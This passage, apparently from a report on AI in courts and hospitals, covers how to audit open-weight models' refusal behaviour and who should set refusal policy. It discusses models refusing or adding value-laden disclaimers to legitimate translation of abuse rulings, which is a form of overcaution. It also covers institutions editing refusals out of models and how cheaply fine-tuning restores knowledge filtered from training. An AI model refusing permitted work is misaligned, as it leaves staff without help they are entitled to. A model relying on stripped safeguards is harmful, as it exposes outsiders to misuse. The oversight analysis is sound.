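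Even matching weights don't prove the model is unchanged. Engineers can store the results of fine-tuning in a small extra file, which the software loads alongside the original. An auditor therefore has to fingerprint everything the running system loads, rather than a folder chosen by an administrator.

The fingerprint also gives no clue to what a change does, so the auditor needs other evidence.

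| Evidence | What an auditor can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of all loaded files | Whether this is the released or approved version | What any difference does |
| Change record | Who changed what, when and why, and who approved it | Changes that nobody recorded |
| System prompt, including old versions | What instructions the model had on a given date | Whether the model followed them |
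| Filter policy and settings | What the filter was supposed to block, and for whom | How often it makes mistakes |
| Logs | What staff asked, and how often the model refused | Requests that bypassed the log |
| Tests before and after a change | How the change affected refusals, harmful compliance and accuracy | Behaviour on requests unlike those in the test |

An auditor can learn more by comparing the fingerprint with the change record than by checking either alone. If the fingerprint changed in March but the change record has no entry for that month, someone bypassed the approval process. The record should name an approver other than the engineer who made the change and include the test results the approver saw. The law requires documentation for high-risk systems, but a court's translation tool may fall outside that category.

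The Swiss court may need such a record even if it never edits a model again. Brunner explains that staff should click a thumbs-up when ChatTF gives a correct answer, so that the court can later specialise the AI for its own needs. Staff are unlikely to give a refusal a thumbs-up. If the court trained a model on the approved answers, the model might refuse less often, even though nobody had decided that it should.

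An institution can also give the auditor a hash of each version on the day it approves that version. The hash doesn't reveal the weights or the confidential files used in training, so the institution could publish it. The institution would also have to keep the old files, which take up about 140 gigabytes for an uncompressed copy of Llama 3.3. Years later, a defence lawyer could then establish which version the court had approved when the model translated a witness statement, and an expert could test that version.

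### How many test prompts are enough?

Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 unrelated prompts, picked at random from a court's work, and the model refuses none of them. The true refusal rate could still be above zero. If the model refuses a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no refusals in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. By convention, the auditor looks for the rate at which this chance is 5%:

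(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives this upper limit approximately, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. For a court that sends 10,000 requests a month, a rate of 1% would still mean 100 refusals a month.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests. If a model declines all 300 in a test, it might still carry out up to 1% of similar ones.

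The calculation works only if the prompts are independent. In the Swiss study, Qwen3 refused none of 5,200 prompts. Dividing 3 by 5,200 gives an upper limit of 0.06% on its refusal rate. That limit is much too low because the prompts came from only 100 passages, 52 from each, and a model that accepts one prompt about a passage will probably accept most of the others.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent prompts such a test is worth:

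equivalent prompts = 5,200 ÷ (1 + 51 × *r*)

Here *r* measures how similar the results are within a passage. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if all 52 prompts always give the same result.

| Similarity within a passage (*r*) | Equivalent independent prompts | Highest plausible refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,200 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 852 | 0.35% |
| 0.3 | 319 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

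These limits are approximate, and the values of *r* are illustrative. An auditor can't estimate *r* from Qwen3's results, because a model that never refuses gives no variation to measure. A cautious auditor would report the 3% limit.

Writing more prompts about the same passages hardly helps. If *r* is 0.3, doubling the number of prompts per passage raises the equivalent total from 319 to only 326, while doubling the number of passages raises it to 638.

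The Swiss test uses only the hardest texts, so an auditor who wants to know the refusal rate in daily work would need a random sample of real requests from the logs. The hard passages are still useful for finding problems that a random sample might miss.

An auditor can also miss a refusal by chance, because some prompts are refused only some of the time. Such refusals were common in the Swiss test. If a model refuses a particular prompt one time in five, a single attempt has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Three attempts would miss it 51% of the time, and 14 attempts about 4%. But repeating a prompt only gives more information about that prompt, so 300 prompts tried three times each provide less information than 900 independent prompts. The auditor should also use the same settings as the staff. Turning off the randomness makes a test easier to repeat but can hide refusals that staff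 encounter.

To measure the effect of a change, the auditor should generate new answers from both the old and new versions, using the same prompts. Reusing old answers can create an apparent improvement, as may have happened with the system prompts in the Swiss study. With 100 requests, an auditor could have detected the large rise in harmful compliance that the Swiss edit caused. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 2%, the auditor would need about 2,300 prompts per version if each version were tested on a separate set.

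### Can auditors test a system that has to stay secret?

Isolating a system protects confidential files and keeps the developer out, but the institution can still let an auditor inspect it on site. Outsiders without such access can test a hospital's public chatbot by typing questions into it, but they can't do this with a model that only staff can use.

Auditors can run their tests inside the institution and take away only the totals. The Swiss court already publishes such figures for its anonymisation software. Brunner reports a recall of 92.26%, the share of relevant details that the software found, and a precision of 92.57%, the share of its suggestions that were right. Neither figure reveals anyone's name. The court could publish a monthly refusal rate for ChatTF in the same way.

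An outside auditor who receives a hospital's test results should repeat at least some of the tests, because an institution's own auditors may leave out faults they know about. The EFK describes a case in Geneva in which a software fault prevented the tax authority from sending companies provisional bills worth several hundred million francs. The canton's own auditors knew about the fault but left it out of their certificate.

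Logs are harder to share than test results. A clerk's requests can show which way a court is leaning before it rules, and a doctor's requests may contain a patient's whole history. An auditor from another branch of government who reads a judge's requests could also seem to interfere with the court's independence. The auditor could avoid this by looking only at closed cases, or a judge from another court could read the logs and report how often the model refused. An outsider can check fingerprints, system prompts and the results of prepared tests without reading any case files.

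Privacy rules may also mean the logs have been deleted. The radiology system in Bonn keeps chats for at most 30 days, so an auditor who visits once a year would find only the last month's chats. The hospital could keep a count of refusals and flags for longer, without names or text, but the works council would have to consent because of its condition on usage statistics.

The most useful test passages for criminal courts describe the abuse of real people. Even when a court has already published the rulings with the names removed, a collection of the worst passages could attract people who enjoy reading them. Posting the collection online would also make the test less reliable, because developers might train on the passages, deliberately or not. A model could then do well on those passages and still refuse similar ones.

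One solution is a gated test set, which a trusted body holds and shares only with people it has vetted. The holder could also run the test itself and send back the scores. Restricting access protects the material but makes the results harder to question, because few people can check whether the passages are representative or the judgments right. The holder could publish how it chose the passages and let a second vetted group repeat the scoring.

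Some systems need auditors with a security clearance and a legal duty of secrecy. The EFK plans to examine military AI in 2026, so confidentiality alone shouldn't rule out an audit of a court's translation model. Finding people with the right skills may be harder, because the auditor has to understand language models and also needs someone who can judge whether a translated ruling or a recommended dose is correct.

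Audit offices can share some of this work. The EFK's *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025) was the Swiss part of a joint exercise by European audit offices. A group like this could agree on a standard procedure for checking weights and refusals, so that each office wouldn't have to invent its own.

### What a public register can show

People can't ask for an audit of a system they have never heard of. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, keeps a public list of AI and other digital tools used in courts. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Many of the new ones use language models to help with legal research and drafting.

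The list gives each tool's name, year of introduction, stage of development, country and intended users, with a short description. It has no field for the underlying model or changes to it, so a court could replace the model or remove its refusals without making the entry inaccurate.

A more useful entry would name the model and version, state whether anyone had changed the weights, and give the date and main results of the last test. It could also include the fingerprint. Naming the model could help attackers look up its known weaknesses, which is a fair concern for a public chatbot. If the model is isolated, though, an attacker would first have to get into the building's network to exploit them. The institution could still keep the exact rules of its filters secret.

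Any such register depends on what institutions report. CEPEJ gets most of its information from a network of national contacts, though anyone can suggest a tool through an online form. Some countries list the parts of a larger system separately, and federal states may use similar tools under different names, so even the number of tools is hard to interpret. CEPEJ also found that countries have no systematic way to collect data on the tools' effects. An auditor could use the register to decide where to look, but would have to verify the entries on site.

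Members of parliament can ask about a system that isn't on any register. In July 2025 a group of Austrian members asked the chancellor whether his department used AI, and if so where and for what purpose. Stocker (2025), the chancellor, replied two months later on the basis of the information available to him. Members could also ask whether anyone had changed a model's weights, but a minister could report only the edits that engineers had recorded.

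## Should the developer, the institution or a public authority set refusal policy?

An auditor can establish that a court has changed its model, but not who had the right to make that decision. People who have written about such questions tend towards four answers. Meta leans towards control by the developer, since it forbids Llama's users to remove safety measures. Wuhrmann and colleagues, one of whom is the Swiss court's head of IT, side with the institution and recommend that criminal courts edit their models. CEPEJ and Germany's senior judges want public bodies, especially judicial ones, to have more control over the AI that courts use. Özcan and colleagues would divide the work among developers, independent evaluators and governments. Their proposal is about which models developers should release, but the same division could apply to refusals.

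### The case for the developer

A developer can look for dangers that a hospital or court would never think to test for. A court choosing a translation tool, for example, would see no reason to measure how much practical help the model could give with biological hazards, and couldn't run the test anyway. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

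The developer also has to consider people outside the institution, because someone could steal the model and use it to harm them. CEPEJ mentions a massive cyberattack on the US federal court system in 2025. A stolen model without refusals would comply with most of the thief's requests. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, describes a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. The results pointed to "the almost complete absence of guardrails" on open-weight models whose refusals had been edited out.

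But a thief would gain little from a court's edited Llama, because edited versions are already public. Theft would matter more if the institution had taught the model something new, such as attack techniques that the developer had left out. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for controlling what institutions add to a model than for controlling which refusals they remove.

Developers also disagree with each other. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The five models in the Swiss court's test each came from a different developer, and each behaved differently. In practice, leaving refusals to the developer means letting the institution choose which developer to use.

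### What a developer can leave out of training

The developer's strongest means of control is the choice of training data, because an edit that removes refusals can't supply missing knowledge.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for the previous model, K3.

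The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Timing may also have limited the effect, because the cuts apparently applied to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. On its Kimi site, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so the model would have kept whatever K3 already knew about hacking. Anyone who wanted the missing skill could also use a DeepSeek model that solved 85.7% of the tasks in Moonshot's test.

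Users can also teach a model what its developer left out. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured the cost of doing so in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre processor and cost $47 to $79. By the formula used earlier, the fine-tuning required less than half a percent as much computation as the original training.

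The result for text is similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable training text could undo the filtering of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from an earlier study for under $100. They still consider strict filtering the most durable safeguard so far for open-weight models, because undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing refusal training. The cost rises with model size, and K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. But only one group has to pay it, because that group can then publish the retrained weights for everyone else.

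Developers may be able to raise the cost further. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out the unwanted text and also repeatedly pushed the model away from the subject during initial training. A 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the cost would rise from under $100 to under $2,000, which might deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

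Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine as the subject to suppress, apparently as a stand-in for something dangerous. A hospital that downloaded such a model would face the same extra work as an attacker to restore the missing knowledge. So the harder an omission is to reverse, the more it matters to legitimate users that the developer chose the right subject.

### The case for the institution

A court or hospital knows who made a request and why, and it has to deal with the consequences when the model refuses. Staff who can't get a translation from the approved system may paste the text into a public chatbot. CEPEJ calls such unauthorised use "shadow AI" and warns that it creates serious security risks for courts. A refusal intended to prevent harm could therefore lead staff to leak confidential files, which the institution was trying to prevent by running its own model.

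Courts also object that a private company's warnings may influence how staff see the evidence. Wuhrmann and colleagues use the term "value coloring" for the effect of selective refusals and disclaimers that reflect the values of a model's designers. Their example comes from a real ruling about a man and his young daughter. The original German uses the verb form for reported speech, but one model's comment introduces the passage as describing "a horrific act of sexual abuse". That comment presents the act as fact, which is a problem if the court still has to decide whether it took place.

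Removing the comment wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the summary that the researchers present as clean also opens with a plain statement of fact and loses the German verb form. The researchers also didn't test whether such comments change anyone's judgment. Judges read disturbing evidence every day and may ignore a warning. Still, a court wouldn't let a translator add moral remarks to a witness statement, even if they didn't affect the verdict.

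Refusals could also slow some cases more than others. In the Swiss material, refusals and disclaimers clustered in the passages ranked most severe. Those passages mostly concerned sexual content or minors, partly because the researchers told the judge models to consider sexual content and the vulnerability of victims when ranking. Even so, a court using one of these models would probably have the most trouble with sexual offences, often against children. The study didn't measure whether any case took longer.

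These are good reasons to let the institution decide, but an institution that knows its work can still make bad decisions about technology. In *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (Buckland, 2025), Robert Buckland, a former British justice secretary, describes how South Wales Police deployed facial recognition without evaluating its potential impact on minority communities. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was unlawful. The police knew their own work, but they examined the effect on other people only after an outside challenge forced them to.

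The argument from accountability also has limits. A hospital can be liable for a wrong dose, but the law largely protects a court's final judgments from claims for damages. An employee with a valid login can also misuse a permissive model for private purposes.

### Judicial independence

Judicial independence means judges decide cases according to the law, without pressure from the government, the parties or anyone else. It gives courts a stronger claim to set their own refusal policy than a hospital or agency has.

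In a joint paper on AI published in April 2026, the presidents of Germany's senior courts warn that general-purpose tools from outside suppliers can influence a court without anyone noticing (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). They add that commercial pressures on suppliers may conflict with the courts' task. They want courts to prefer open-source software when it is equally suitable, to avoid depending on a single supplier and, where possible, to avoid suppliers that don't disclose their training data. Courts that followed the last recommendation would have to give up most open-weight models, including Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen, but could keep Apertus, whose developers have disclosed its training data.

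Judicial independence also limits what the state may decide. State justice ministries run much of the computing for German courts. The court presidents accept that an employer may prescribe particular software for simple procedures. Any further rule about using AI to develop the content of a decision, whether a requirement or a prohibition, must respect that independence.

A refusal policy can be a prohibition of this kind. If a ministry configured a model not to summarise certain evidence, the government would be deciding how a judge could work through the file, possibly in a case against that government. Saying that "the institution" should set the policy is therefore too vague. In a court, judges should approve the rules and the IT department should carry them out.

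This doesn't entitle judges to a model without limits. If a model refuses to summarise a file, the judge can still read it, and a refusal to help threaten a witness doesn't reduce the judge's independence.

### The case for a public authority

Companies and hospitals make decisions that affect people who have no vote in either. A legislature can take those people's interests into account and apply one rule everywhere, so that pharmacists at two hospitals in the same city can ask a model the same questions. Some of the necessary bodies already exist. Medical regulators license doctors and medicines, and many countries have a judicial council that oversees the courts with some independence from the government.

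Existing guidance for courts doesn't include a refusal policy. UNESCO's non-binding 2025 guidelines on AI in courts ask for human oversight and auditable systems. CEPEJ treats security as a responsibility that courts share with AI providers, and expects both to maintain safeguards. That works for a hosted service, but once a court has downloaded a model, the provider has no safeguards left to maintain. The German paper is more specific. It calls for regular certification of systems that help produce decisions, either by an outside body or by the judiciary's own governing bodies, and for neutral experts to audit systems and training data for discrimination.

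The usual objection to having a public authority set refusal policy is that public authorities are slow. Buckland expects a long wait for national and international regulators, and wants the justice system to organise its own oversight in the meantime. The EU, for example, has postponed the duties it set for high-risk AI systems in courts. Zhang finds that, for the most dangerous uses of AI, governments have mostly required developers to be transparent and have rarely prescribed particular safeguards. CEPEJ sees no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer, and countries still lack systematic data on its effects in court. A regulator writing a refusal policy today would have little information about how existing refusals affect anyone.

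A few public bodies do test models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, and warned that open models' growing skill in cyberattacks creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Several of its staff also worked on the protein experiment described above. But these tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. A court needs to know whether the model will translate a rape judgment into French, which a public body would have to test separately.

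A public authority may also want refusals for its own purposes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, and Özcan and colleagues say they mainly address matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A European ministry that downloads a Chinese model may therefore get refusals that a foreign government wanted.

A country can avoid this by training its own model. CEPEJ sees growing interest in such models and cites Apertus in Switzerland and Bielik in Poland. Public institutions that train a model also make the developer's decisions about refusals. They can still make choices that a court dislikes, as the disclaimers from Apertus in the Swiss test show.

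### Dividing the decision

The main argument for dividing the decision among the three parties is that each knows something the others don't. Under this division, the developer would block a short list of catastrophic uses, such as help with biological weapons. The institution would set all other rules and put them in writing. An outside body would check that the institution followed its rules and had not changed the developer's list.

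The written rules should name the people responsible for the system as well as the requests it must refuse. According to the technology news site TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that deploy AI agents to decide, before connecting a system to real data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A court or hospital could answer the same questions on the first page of its refusal policy.

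A written policy doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Kucherenko and colleagues found that even mentioning the court can make a model refuse more. An institution may therefore have to replace a model that doesn't follow its policy.

The harder problem is whether the developer's short list can hold once people have the weights. That depends on whom it has to stop:

- Ordinary employees can't change the weights, so trained refusals and access controls will stop most of them.
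- An institution could remove the refusals by editing the model or weaken them by accident. An outside body could detect the changed file by its fingerprint and then test the model on the forbidden subjects.
- A thief, or anyone who downloads the model at home, answers to no auditor. Only missing knowledge gets in the way, and the experiments above suggest that restoring it can be cheap.

Divided control is therefore a workable rule for institutions that let outsiders inspect them. It can't stop everyone from changing the model's guardrails, but neither can the other three arrangements.

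The list also has to be short because a developer can leave out a subject only if it can separate that subject from what its users need. A court can work well with a model that knows little about dangerous viruses. Hacking is much harder to separate from programming, as the small effect of Moonshot's cuts suggests.

For subjects that a few institutions do need, developers might eventually offer two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe research on confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights, which the developer can then delete before release. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users, such as a government laboratory that studies pathogens. It would have to decide whom to trust, and anyone who stole the complete version would get the dangerous knowledge too.

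### Three requests

The four arrangements give different results for the kinds of request that have come up in courts, hospitals and agencies.

| Request | Developer decides | Institution decides | Public authority decides | Divided control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court clerk wants a child-abuse ruling translated | Varies by model: on the hardest texts, GPT-OSS 20B refused 7% of translations and Qwen3 none | Allowed for staff with access to the case | Probably allowed, once someone has written the rule | Allowed, with a ban on creating new abuse material |
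| A clinician asks about lethal doses | Often answered, but the model can't confirm who is asking | Allowed for clinical staff, according to their login | Allowed for licensed professionals, perhaps only with an approved tool | Allowed by role, with outside tests of accuracy |
| An agency's security team asks for exploit code | Often refused by closed models, rarely by open-weight ones | Allowed for named staff | Depends on the agency's legal powers | Allowed for named staff and listed systems, with outside approval |

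Translating the ruling is the easiest case. Wuhrmann and colleagues describe translation and summary as transformations of a document the institution already holds. The translation gives the clerk no new means of harming anyone, so the developer's concern for outsiders hardly applies. The court should decide whether to allow it, and allowing it would not weaken the ban on sexual material about children, because translating a judgment is a different task from inventing such material. A member of staff might still open these files without a professional reason, but access rights and logs deal with that better than a refusal, which would also stop the clerk assigned to the case.

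When hospital staff ask a model about lethal doses, a refusal or a wrong number usually puts the hospital's own patient most at risk. The hospital can verify that a user is a pharmacist, so it should decide who may ask. It is less able to judge whether the answers are correct. A medicines regulator could help by maintaining a set of dosing questions with verified answers and publishing each model's results. The regulator wouldn't need to decide what any particular nurse may ask.

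Exploit code is the hardest case because the people it could harm are mostly outside the agency. The developer has little influence, since the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused requests for it. In practice the agency decides. It argues that any lawful use should be allowed, but that rule doesn't protect outsiders if an employee misuses the code or someone steals it.

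The outside check therefore matters more here than in the other two cases. Someone independent of the security team, such as an inspector general, could approve a list of the systems the team may attack and later compare the logs with that list. The approval has to come before the model writes any code, because the team couldn't wait for a committee to meet during a break-in.
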